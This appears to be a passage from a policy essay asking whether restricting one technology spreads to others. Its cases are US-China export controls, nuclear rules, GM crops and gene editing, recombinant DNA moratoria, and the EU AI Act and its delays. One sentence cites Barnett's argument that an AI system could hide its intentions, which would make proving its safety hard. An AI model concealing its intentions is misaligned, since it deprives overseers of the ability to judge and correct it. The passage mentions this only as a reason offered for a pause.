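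In April 2025 China began to require licences for several rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors. The shortages threatened car production in Europe as well as the United States. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents these licences as a response to the chip controls. Tariffs are a more likely cause, because President Trump had announced steep new ones two days earlier, and China announced the licences on the same day as its own tariffs on American goods. If so, the case doesn't quite fit the concern of critics of AI regulation that restricting one technology leads to restricting others, because China was responding to a tax on trade.

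The two sides cut their tariffs in May, but the rare earths were slow to arrive, and the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that the United States would lift such measures as the rare earths arrived. In July it lifted the software restriction and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that the government had blocked in April. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. The government was willing to trade away the H20 restriction even though it had defended it as a matter of national security.

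At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China greatly widened its controls on rare earths and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said its controls were legitimate in their own right, but also complained about the recent American ones. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each side suspended its autumn measures for a year. The matching suspensions suggest that China's rule on batteries had become linked to the American rule on company ownership. China also suspended most of the December 2024 ban, but kept the April licensing requirements.

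Restrictions can also loosen for domestic reasons. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. This time he cited American jobs and a 25 percent share of the revenue for the government rather than minerals.

### What happened in 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of other Chinese entities to its list of companies it says support China's military. China then barred its exporters from sending ten American companies any goods with both civilian and military uses. The commerce ministry said it was acting "in response to the US government's egregious act", according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026). One of the ten runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. But analysts interviewed for *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026)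 thought China had been careful not to escalate. It had left out Nvidia, and the companies it targeted depended little on Chinese supplies.

On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. They include AI that writes malicious code, the core technology of large language models, and ways of genetically modifying dangerous microbes. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

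China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also said it partly wanted to prevent misuse of AI. So officials did not connect the draft to American chip controls, though rivalry with the United States probably influenced it.

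China's draft list of export controls covers AI, gene therapy and solar panels. It resembles what critics of AI regulation predict, but the AI controls can't have caused the others because all three appeared in the same draft. Fear of misuse could explain the controls on malicious code and microbes, but hardly those on solar panels. According to analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China used to rely on foreign technology and now also has technology of its own that it doesn't want to lose, which would be a common cause of all three controls.

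The catalogue made it easy to restrict many technologies together, just as an existing agency makes it easier to introduce a new licence. But China had the catalogue long before the chip dispute. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave the government a say over any sale of the video app TikTok. The catalogue covers only exports, so Chinese companies can still develop everything on it at home.

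In early November both governments extended their suspensions until January 2027. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese agencies said they were carrying out what the two leaders and their negotiators had agreed. A week later the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This rule tightened control over one technology to enforce an existing restriction. The Commerce Department openly linked it to its earlier rules, which Chinese companies could evade by renting chips abroad.

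China threatened countermeasures, and it could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban expire. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension by two months. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch". China had imposed the 2024 ban within a day of tighter chip controls. When chip controls tightened again in 2026, it at first issued only a warning, because both leaders wanted to preserve the truce.

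### Coal, steel and the next sector

In his 1958 book *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas described another way for rules to spread between countries, without a dispute. In 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Haas argued that common rules in one sector create pressure for common rules in the next, because the sectors depend on each other. This became known as functional spillover.

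National railways, for example, charged more to carry coal across a border than within one country. These charges could keep foreign coal out as effectively as a tariff, so the authority pressed governments to change them. In 1953 the common market in steel led to a dispute between France and Germany over which country's sales tax should apply to steel. Companies and trade unions also got used to taking their demands to the authority, and some began to want common rules for other industries. In 1957 the six governments signed treaties on a general common market and on nuclear energy.

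The railway charges are good evidence for Haas's mechanism, since they could have undone the rules on coal. The 1957 treaties are weaker evidence, because the same governments wanted to prevent another war and bind West Germany to its neighbours, which could explain both the coal and steel community and the treaties. Many of the common rules also removed tariffs and quotas, so the spread of joint decision-making did not necessarily mean more restriction.

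Haas's critics pointed out that governments could refuse the next step. The French parliament had rejected a common European army in 1954. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from European meetings for about seven months in a dispute over farm funding and majority voting. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that governments might share control of tariffs but would keep control of diplomacy and defence. Haas accepted that he had underestimated leaders like de Gaulle. By 1975 he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent, partly because problems such as energy and pollution extended beyond Europe, so a common European rule was no longer the obvious answer.

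The single market and the euro later revived interest in functional spillover. But even in Haas's original version, pressure for common rules spreads between sectors that depend on each other. Common rules on AI might lead governments to agree on rules for data centres, but they would not create the same pressure to agree on rules for supersonic aircraft.

### Bargaining chips or a lasting habit?

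If restrictions in the chip dispute were only meant as leverage, they should disappear once the two sides reach a deal, and many did. The United States dropped its restrictions on design software and the H20 chip, and suspended its rule on company ownership. China suspended its wider rare-earth controls and most of its December 2024 ban.

Other restrictions stayed in force. China still requires licences under its April 2025 rules, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China's ban on supplying American military users remained throughout the suspension. The United States still restricts exports of its best chips. In most of these cases, the technology has military uses and the governments had reasons to control it whatever the other side did, which is closer to what Haas called substantive linkage. Both governments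 have also gained practice in controlling exports, and they can reinstate a suspended rule more easily than they can write a new one.

The dispute is therefore some of the best evidence that restrictions on one technology can lead to restrictions on others. Several restrictions came soon after another government imposed its own, officials sometimes gave that as the reason, and the two sides later suspended them together. But nothing in the dispute shows a broader culture of restriction, in which either government became more willing to restrict unrelated technologies at home.

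The mechanism also requires the first restriction to harm another country. An export ban gives China a reason to withhold gallium, and a treaty that punishes countries for staying out might too, but a law that requires American AI developers to get a licence gives it little reason to. Retaliation could last a long time, because a government that believes uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would be unwilling to trade its restrictions for minerals.

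## What happened after earlier technologies were restricted?

In the chip dispute, both governments chose restrictions partly to put pressure on each other. If restrictions also spread without that motive, the histories of technologies that governments restricted long ago should show signs of it. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and DNA splicing in laboratories are good cases to examine because each was new when the restrictions came, and decades have passed since.

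If restricting one technology leads to restricting others, the most similar technologies should be restricted first and unrelated ones later, if at all. Even if a later restriction fits this pattern, it counts as evidence only if it came after the first restriction, can be traced to it, doesn't share a common cause with it, and can be checked against a comparison case.

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. Its actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in 1975, made the safety rules much stricter, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to Jeffrey Heninger's essay for AI Impacts, after 1978 no company started building a reactor that it later finished until 2013, when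 work began on one in Georgia.

Strict rules were only one of the reasons. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and borrowing became expensive. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and they later cancelled every one they had ordered from 1974 on.

The rules held back other kinds of reactor. The NRC had written them for reactors that use ordinary water as a coolant, so anyone with a different design had to apply for exemptions (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Heninger thinks American rules slowed research worldwide. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, still follows the design of one that a Tennessee laboratory ran from 1965 to 1969.

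Strict rules for fission did not extend to fusion, which releases energy by joining atoms instead of splitting them, though it was the obvious next candidate. In 2023 the NRC chose to regulate fusion machines much like particle accelerators, which face far lighter rules. It also left fusion machines out of its new reactor rules and is writing separate ones for them, according to a summary by PRIA (2026).

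Technologies less closely related to nuclear reactors did well. Personal computers and biotechnology both became large industries after 1978, and American power stations generated more than twice as much electricity from coal in 2000 as in 1975. The US government banned supersonic flights over land in 1973, before most of the tightening of restrictions on reactors, so most of that tightening could not have led to the ban.

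Germany is the best-known example of a temporary halt to nuclear power that became permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The accident revived an older plan. A 2002 law had aimed to close them all by about the same date, but Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives a few months before Fukushima.

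Germany restricted other energy technologies after its nuclear phase-out. In 2012 it limited underground storage of carbon dioxide to a few trial sites, and in 2016 it banned most fracking for gas. But France banned fracking in 2011 while it got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, so opposition to fracking evidently didn't depend on a nuclear phase-out. Environmentalism could explain all three German restrictions. Germany kept funding fusion research, and its scientists switched on a large experimental machine in 2015.

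### The loosening of nuclear rules

American nuclear rules have recently loosened, which shows that restrictions don't always keep tightening. In 2019 and 2024 Congress passed laws to speed up reactor licensing, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reform itself. In March 2026 the NRC finished its first new set of licensing rules since 1989, which applies to any type of reactor. According to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, only two reactors had started operating under the previous process in nearly 40 years. An NRC official told Nuclear News that the agency now expects to approve a design within 18 months, and that an application could cost half as much as before, or less.

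In April the NRC relaxed its hearing requirements, citing the 2024 law and the president's order (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). In July it proposed a much larger, 553-page revision, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). In November it limited its independent safety committee to reviewing new designs and the most important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

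It took more than four decades after Three Mile Island for the rules on nuclear power to loosen this much, so people who lose a technology to strict rules may not live to get it back. Two weeks after his order on nuclear power, Trump told regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land. J. Storrs Hall blames both restrictions on one change of mood around 1970. They began to loosen together under a president who wanted less regulation of many kinds, so the loosening also appears to have had a common cause.

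Unusual nuclear reactor designs are the only case where obstacles can clearly be traced to the rules on ordinary reactors, and most people would call both kinds of reactor the same technology.

### From GM crops to nanotechnology

European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, wrote stricter rules for them in 2001 and 2003, and resumed approvals only in 2004. Ichim (2020) notes in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* that just two EU countries still grew a GM crop, on a small area.

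Nanotechnology, which uses structures less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, seemed likely to be restricted too. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers 2012) shows that it had most of the features that had made GM crops controversial. Scientists were unsure about the risks, and some carbon nanotubes resembled asbestos fibres. Large chemical companies were developing it. There was also a frightening story about microscopic robots that copy themselves until they turn the whole world into "grey goo".

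Campaigners tried to restrict nanotechnology. At a meeting in the European Parliament in 2003, some participants called for a moratorium on research. In 2006 Green members tried but failed to have EU law treat every nanomaterial as a chemical of very high concern. A parliamentary committee later tried to ban food made with nanotechnology until it had passed special safety tests, but the Commission and the national governments rejected this.

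The nanotechnology rules that passed were milder. The EU required cosmetics companies to name nanomaterials on their labels, and France made companies report the nanomaterials they used. Meanwhile, the EU's spending on nanotechnology research grew from about €45 million a year around 2000 to a planned €3.5 billion for 2007 to 2013, or about €500 million a year.

Jaspers thinks the dispute over GM crops helps explain why nanotechnology caused so little controversy. The European Commission had invested heavily in nanotechnology and wanted to avoid a similar dispute, so it studied the risks early, paid for discussions with campaigners, and adjusted existing laws gradually. He admits it is hard to prove what officials learned from the GM dispute. The comparison was familiar, since 15 of the 17 experts interviewed for *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology* made it when they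 discussed food and pesticides. Nanotechnology also caused little controversy because environmental groups had little money or staff to spare while they were fighting over GM crops and chemicals, and because fewer than half of Europeans had heard of it.

If Jaspers is right, the restrictions on GM crops affected how governments treated the next technology, but mainly by making them keen to avoid another fight. The labels on cosmetics could still be a small spillover. They came after the GM rules, which also require labels, and the United States, which approved GM crops readily, has no such requirement for cosmetics. But nobody has traced the cosmetics labels to the GM ones, and research on how nanoparticles move through the body gave legislators a separate reason to act.

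### From GM crops to gene editing

The link between GM rules and gene editing is much easier to trace. With CRISPR, a gene-editing tool described in 2012, breeders can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. The EU's main GM law, which dates from 2001, covers any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally, but it exempts plants that breeders make by using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

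Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups argued in court that newer methods of causing mutations should not be exempt from the EU's GMO law. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, agreed and ruled that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. According to the court's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the new techniques can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and they produce new varieties far faster than the old ones. The court concluded that exempting them would defeat the purpose of the law and ignore the precautionary principle. According to *Roads Forward for European GMO Policy*, the ruling applied no matter how small the change to the DNA was.

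A court ruling changed the legal status of gene-edited crops overnight, although no legislature had voted to restrict gene editing. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," said Stefan Jansson, a Swedish professor, of his gene-edited cabbage, as quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018). The ruling also reclassified the camelina, an oilseed crop, in an English field trial that had started seven weeks earlier. In *Europe’s first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?*, Faure and Napier (2018) feared that the ruling would stop publicly funded research from reaching farmers.

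*The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture* (Schmidt, Belisle and Frommer, 2020) found that only the EU and New Zealand had put gene-edited plants under existing GM rules through a court decision. Argentina had exempted edited crops without foreign DNA in 2015, and Chile, Brazil and Colombia soon adopted similar exemptions. Argentina and Brazil also regulate GM crops, so having GM rules doesn't by itself lead to restrictions on gene editing. Their regulators count a plant as GM only if it contains a new combination of genetic material, which a small edit doesn't create.

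The United States regulated GM crops under an older law on plant pests, because developers often inserted new genes with DNA from a bacterium that infects plants. Most gene-edited plants contain none of this DNA once breeding is finished, so they fall outside the rules.

Schmidt and colleagues say that big companies moved their advanced breeding programmes out of Europe after the ruling. They add that only 8 percent of patents on using CRISPR in agriculture come from Europe, compared with 60 percent from China. The patent figures are weak evidence of the ruling's effect, though. They come from a study published in 2019, so inventors must have filed most of the applications before the court decided.

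Hostility to GM food could be a common cause, since it probably motivated some of the groups that sued. But this hostility seems to have been fading. Ichim reports that the share of Europeans concerned about GM ingredients in food fell from 63 percent in 2005 to 27 percent in 2019. Some of that drop comes from a change in the question, because the 2019 survey asked people to pick their main concerns from a list. Legislators' own actions on gene editing are better evidence.

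### Where the EU's gene-editing law stands

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments adopted a law that frees many gene-edited plants from the GM rules. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the law's two categories. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will need only a check that they belong in that category. Plants with larger or more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorization, and national governments can still ban farmers from growing them.

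According to the European Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the GM rules cover all of these plants until then. Gene-edited plants will by then have spent ten years under rules written before CRISPR existed. England had the same rules when Britain left the EU, and in 2023 it passed its own law to exempt such plants.

The old dispute over GM crops still affects the EU's new law on gene-edited plants. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide don't qualify for the simpler procedure, however small the edit. These were the two most common traits in GM crops, and Parliament asked for the exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants*. Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants at all. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti,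 2026) notes that the EU still has no similar procedure for farm animals or microorganisms.

This case passes all four tests better than the other cases. The GM law came first, the court ruling connects it to gene editing, and countries with narrower definitions did not restrict similar plants. Legislators also loosened the restriction once they had a choice, which suggests that they would not have imposed one as strict from scratch. However, gene editing may not be a different technology. The court thought its risks were similar to those of older genetic modification, and anyone who agrees could call this a ratchet within one technology. But legislators passed the law in 2001, before the gene-editing techniques it came to restrict were invented.

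### Recombinant DNA

GM crops depend on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it, such as putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards.

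The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned these safeguards into detailed guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the lab. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments. Nobody had become ill, and tests had made the worst dangers look unlikely. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to put the guidelines into law but passed none.

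Recombinant DNA then spread quickly. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria. By 2007 farmers were planting about 90 percent of the country's soybean land with GM varieties that tolerate weedkillers, according to Kuzma, Najmaie and Larson (2009). Kuzma and colleagues date the start of American oversight of GM organisms to the Asilomar conference. Regulation continued after the laboratory rules were relaxed, and other agencies took over much of it as the technology moved to farms.

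In 1975 two biologists in Cambridge, England, discovered how to produce large amounts of a single antibody by fusing cells. The American guidelines didn't cover this closely related work because the method didn't join pieces of DNA. Such antibodies soon became standard in medical tests.

The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA also covered gene therapy, which puts recombinant DNA into patients. From the late 1980s, the NIH committee that had overseen laboratory experiments also reviewed proposed treatments, and it kept a role in this until 2019. An existing body clearly took on a new technology in this case. But Britain created a separate committee for gene therapy in 1993, so concern for patients would probably have led to some kind of review in the United States anyway. Gene therapy therefore doesn't show that restricting one technology led to restricting another. There is no sign that the moratorium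 on recombinant DNA experiments led to any restrictions outside biology.

### Why some moratoria end and others last

A moratorium is a halt declared as temporary or without an end date. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans. His short-lived examples are the moratorium on recombinant DNA, a 2014 halt to American funding for "gain of function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and a partial halt to genetic screening in 2013. His lasting examples are the bans on human cloning, on editing genes that children would inherit (germline editing), and on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

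Some of these cases don't fit neatly into his division. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests in 1958, but the halt collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever. The 1963 treaty ended their atmospheric tests a second time. The halt on gain of function research ended in 2017, but in May 2025 Trump again ordered a halt to funding for the most dangerous work.

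The clearest difference between the restrictions that lasted and those that didn't is how many people wanted the activity to resume. Thousands of biologists wanted to use recombinant DNA, and companies could see products in it. The lasting bans required people to give up little. Hardly anyone needed cloning to have a child, and parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. The nuclear powers could keep testing underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union each set off more bombs after the treaty than before it.

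The reason for the halt also matters. Biologists in 1974 worried about accidents, and they could reduce that worry with experiments. Many people oppose cloning because they think copying a person is wrong, and no safety test would change their minds.

Barnett expects governments would keep extending a pause on AI. Developers might never prove that a system is safe, because it could be hiding its intentions. Like Nick Bostrom, he thinks progress could jump when a pause ends, and fear of that jump would be another reason to wait. People with other motives, such as workers worried about their jobs, might also support the pause.

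These are good reasons to expect a long pause, but recombinant DNA is a partial counterexample. Nobody could prove in 1975 that it was safe either. Scientists started with the less risky experiments, and the NIH relaxed the rules as the results came in. An AI pause that allowed similar research would be easier to end than one that required proof of safety at the start. Far more people also want to use AI than ever wanted to use human cloning.

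### Did the lasting bans spread?

The 1963 treaty affected more than weapons. It forbids nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and also "any other nuclear explosion" there. American engineers had hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Others were designing Orion, a spacecraft that would ride on a series of small nuclear blasts. Heninger lists both ideas among the nuclear technologies that people proposed but never developed. The treaty made Orion illegal to fly, though the project was also short of money and supporters. The treaty did not affect nuclear power stations, and American utilities ordered dozens later in the 1960s.

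Bans on human cloning covered medical research in some countries but not in others. Canada's 2004 law forbids creating a human clone for any purpose, including to obtain stem cells. Britain's 2001 law made it a crime only to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and in 2004 British regulators licensed scientists to clone embryos for research. Both countries agreed that nobody should give birth to a clone, but Canada wrote a broader ban. Canadians may also have been more opposed to embryo research in general.

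Since 2015 Congress has restricted germline editing by barring American regulators from considering any trial that uses an embryo with a genetic change that children could inherit. The rule also blocks mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of another woman's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain diseases. Britain bans editing embryos for pregnancy too, but it made an exception for mitochondrial donation in 2015. The American rule doesn't cover edits to the cells of an existing patient, and in 2023 regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease.

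In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos. China tightened its rules on human gene editing, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the scandal may also have delayed its rules for edited crops, a very different use of the technology. China introduced a simplified procedure for such crops in January 2022, so any delay lasted a few years.

### How much depends on the legal definition?

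In these cases, restrictions passed fairly easily to technologies that fell under the same legal definition, and seldom went further:

| Restriction | Fell under it | Stayed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor rules | Reactors with other coolants | Fusion |
| EU law on GM organisms | Gene-edited plants | Nanotechnology |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | Gene therapy | Antibodies from fused cells |
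| 1963 test ban treaty | Nuclear explosives for canals, Orion | Nuclear power stations |
| US rule on inherited genetic changes | Mitochondrial donation | Editing a patient's own cells |

This pattern is partly true by definition, because a law applies to whatever it covers. But legislators often covered more than they had in mind, and similar technologies just outside the wording mostly went unrestricted. Similarity alone could explain some of the table, since gene-edited plants are far more like other GM crops than nanoparticles are. The best evidence that wording matters on its own comes from places that treated the same technology differently, as the EU and Argentina did with edited crops, and Britain and the United States did with mitochondrial donation.

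The definition of what a restriction covers can change. The EU has rewritten its rules for gene-edited plants, and the NRC decided on its own that fusion should not be classed with reactors. Restrictions have also spread to technologies outside the original definition when there was a strong practical reason. Congress extended railway controls to trucks because they competed with railways, and Utah's legislators targeted VPNs because people used them to evade age checks.

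Famous cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that governments have restricted 100 technologies and that 10 of those restrictions led to others. If historians have written about half of those 10 but only a tenth of the other 90, a reader will find 14 cases, 5 of which led to other restrictions. That is 36 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The selection of cases can also make spread look rarer than it is. Heninger collected his examples to show that a society can stop one technology and otherwise carry on as before, so he had no reason to look for restrictions that spread.

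The only evidence for the pattern in the table is the few cases that suggested it, so it is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a finding. To test it, someone could list every technology law that a dozen countries passed in a decade such as the 1990s, note which later inventions fell inside each law's definitions and which fell just outside, and compare what happened to the two groups.

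## What has AI regulation done to other technologies so far?

Governments began seriously regulating AI only in 2023, so AI regulation has a much shorter record than regulation of nuclear power or GM crops. But the EU, the United States and Britain have treated AI quite differently since then, and all three have also changed their rules on other technologies. The EU passed a general AI law. The US federal government required the largest developers to report on their models, then revoked the requirement. Britain has passed no general AI law. If restricting AI leads governments to restrict other technologies, the EU should by now be tightening its rules on other technologies more than the United States and Britain are.

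The table gives a prominent measure since 2023 for each technology. The "yes" or "no" at the end of a cell shows whether the people behind the measure gave AI regulation as a reason.

| Technology | EU | US federal government | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Tighter, then partly looser: AI Act (August 2024); delays, cuts and two new bans (July 2026) | Looser: reporting duties from October 2023 revoked (January 2025) | Slightly tighter: crime to make sexual deepfakes of adults without consent (June 2025) |
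| Nuclear power | Looser: faster permits for factories that make nuclear equipment (June 2024). No | Looser: order to reform the regulator (May 2025), new licensing rules (March 2026). No | Looser: plan to allow reactors outside eight named sites (February 2025). No |
| Gene-edited crops | Looser: many plants freed from GM rules (June 2026, applies from July 2028). No | Tighter: court struck down exemptions (December 2024). No | Looser, in England only: 2023 Act and 2025 Regulations. No |
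| Drones and supersonic flight | Tighter: new rules on AI safety parts in drones must reflect the AI Act (August 2024). Yes | Mixed: order to end the ban on supersonic flight over land (June 2025); bar on new foreign-made drones (December 2025). No | Tighter: online test for flying drones of 100 grams or more, down from 250 (January 2026). No |
| Data centres | Tighter: duty to report energy and water use (September 2023). No | Looser: faster federal permits (July 2025). No | Looser: zones with faster planning decisions (January 2025). No |
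| Personal data | Looser: more companies may use sensitive data to check AI for bias (July 2026). Yes | Tighter: limits on selling bulk sensitive data to China and other rivals (April 2025). No | Looser: more freedom to let computers make decisions about people (June 2025). No |

Of the 15 cells on technologies other than AI, nine show looser rules, five show tighter ones and one is mixed. Britain loosened its rules in four of its five cells, the EU in three and the United States in two, so the EU is in the middle even though it has by far the strictest AI law. A different choice of measures would change these counts a little, and five cells each may be too few to reveal a small effect.

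Gene-edited crops are the worst fit for the claim that restricting one technology leads to restricting others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) exempted many of these plants from the GM rules less than two years after the AI Act came into force. According to its preamble, the old law was too strict for small edits and hard to enforce, since laboratories sometimes can't distinguish an edit from a natural mutation.

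American rules on genetically engineered crops became stricter just before the federal government dropped its AI rules. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the Department of Agriculture's 2020 rule on genetically engineered organisms, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The ruling ended the department's exemptions for plants that conventional breeding could also produce. The court objected to how the department had made the rule, according to National Law Review's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2024). Developers were still using the older procedures in November 2026, when the department announced a new petition to free an engineered maize from regulation, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

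Within the United Kingdom, only England has loosened its rules on gene-edited crops. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that shops in Scotland and Wales may sell gene-edited English produce, but farmers there may not grow it. The national approach to AI is the same across Britain, so it can't explain the difference.

The growth of AI has affected other rules more than AI regulation has, mostly by loosening them. President Trump mentioned AI's need for electricity in his order on nuclear regulation, and the American and British measures on data centres were meant to help AI companies build. The American limits on selling personal data are an exception. In the 2024 order behind them, President Biden warned that rival countries could use AI to exploit the data.

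AI regulation played a part in only two cells. In one, the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on drone safety parts that use AI. This doesn't affect drones without AI. In the other, AI regulation loosened a restriction. European law generally forbids companies from processing sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. But a company may need this data to check whether its AI treats some groups unfairly, so the AI Act let developers of some systems use it for this purpose under strict conditions. In July 2026, the EU extended this permission to more companies.

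All of this is weak evidence about what a strict AI law would do. No government has halted AI development, and the EU's heaviest duties don't apply yet, so Europeans have had no chance to get used to them. The loosening also has an obvious common cause. The Trump administration wants less regulation of most industries, and European politicians worry that their companies are falling behind. The European Parliament voted to delay parts of the AI Act on 16 June 2026 and adopted the law on gene-edited plants the next day. The preambles of both laws mention competitiveness. If the AI Act had made politicians slightly more inclined to restrict gene editing, their worry about competitiveness could easily have outweighed the effect.

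### How the EU built its AI law from older ones

The AI Act is better evidence that restrictions spread from other technologies to AI than the reverse. Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many products, including toys, lifts and medical devices, in much the same way. Legislators set broad safety requirements, and standards organizations work out the technical details. The manufacturer then shows that its product meets the requirements, sometimes with the help of an outside inspector, and puts a CE mark on it.

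The AI Act applies this system to AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in a regulated product or for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. As under the older laws, authorities presume that a company meets the requirements if it follows the official standards.

Other parts of the AI Act resemble the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Both laws cover foreign companies that serve Europeans, and both set the largest fines as a share of worldwide turnover. The privacy law requires organizations to assess the risks to people before using personal data in dangerous ways, and the AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on people's rights in a similar way. The legal text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets users copy relevant parts of one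 assessment into the other because the two overlap so much.

The EU's AI Act reuses clauses from earlier product and privacy laws, which fits the idea that one set of rules makes the next easier to write. But Britain kept its own versions of those earlier laws after it left the EU and still hasn't passed a general AI law, so the older laws probably influenced the form of the AI Act more than the decision to have one. The EU may also have wanted both a privacy law and an AI law because it prefers general rules to separate ones for each industry.

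The EU has since written some of its AI requirements into other laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the July 2026 amendments, describes changes to the laws on machinery and civil aviation. By August 2028 the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, so that manufacturers don't have to comply with two overlapping laws. Companies that make cranes with AI safety systems would have faced these requirements under the AI Act anyway, and those that make cranes without AI face no new requirements.

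The aviation amendments go slightly further, adding a clause to seven articles of the aviation law under which the Commission must consider the AI Act's requirements when it makes rules on AI safety parts. This extends the AI Act's influence, but again only to AI. If critics counted every such clause as a restriction on another technology, they would find many, because companies are putting AI into almost everything.

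### How much of the AI Act is left?

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027.

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these deadlines. It postponed the duties for AI used in areas such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products by a year, to August 2028. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

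*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the official reasons, which are largely practical. Standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose author has since updated the timeline. By October 2026 the organizations had published one standard, on quality management. The EU had decades of experience with product standards, but it didn't have people who could quickly agree on what counts as an accurate or robust AI system. Experience with earlier rules helped less than the drafters had apparently assumed.

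The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could go on selling the same program to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. If it released the program two months later, it would have to meet them from the start.

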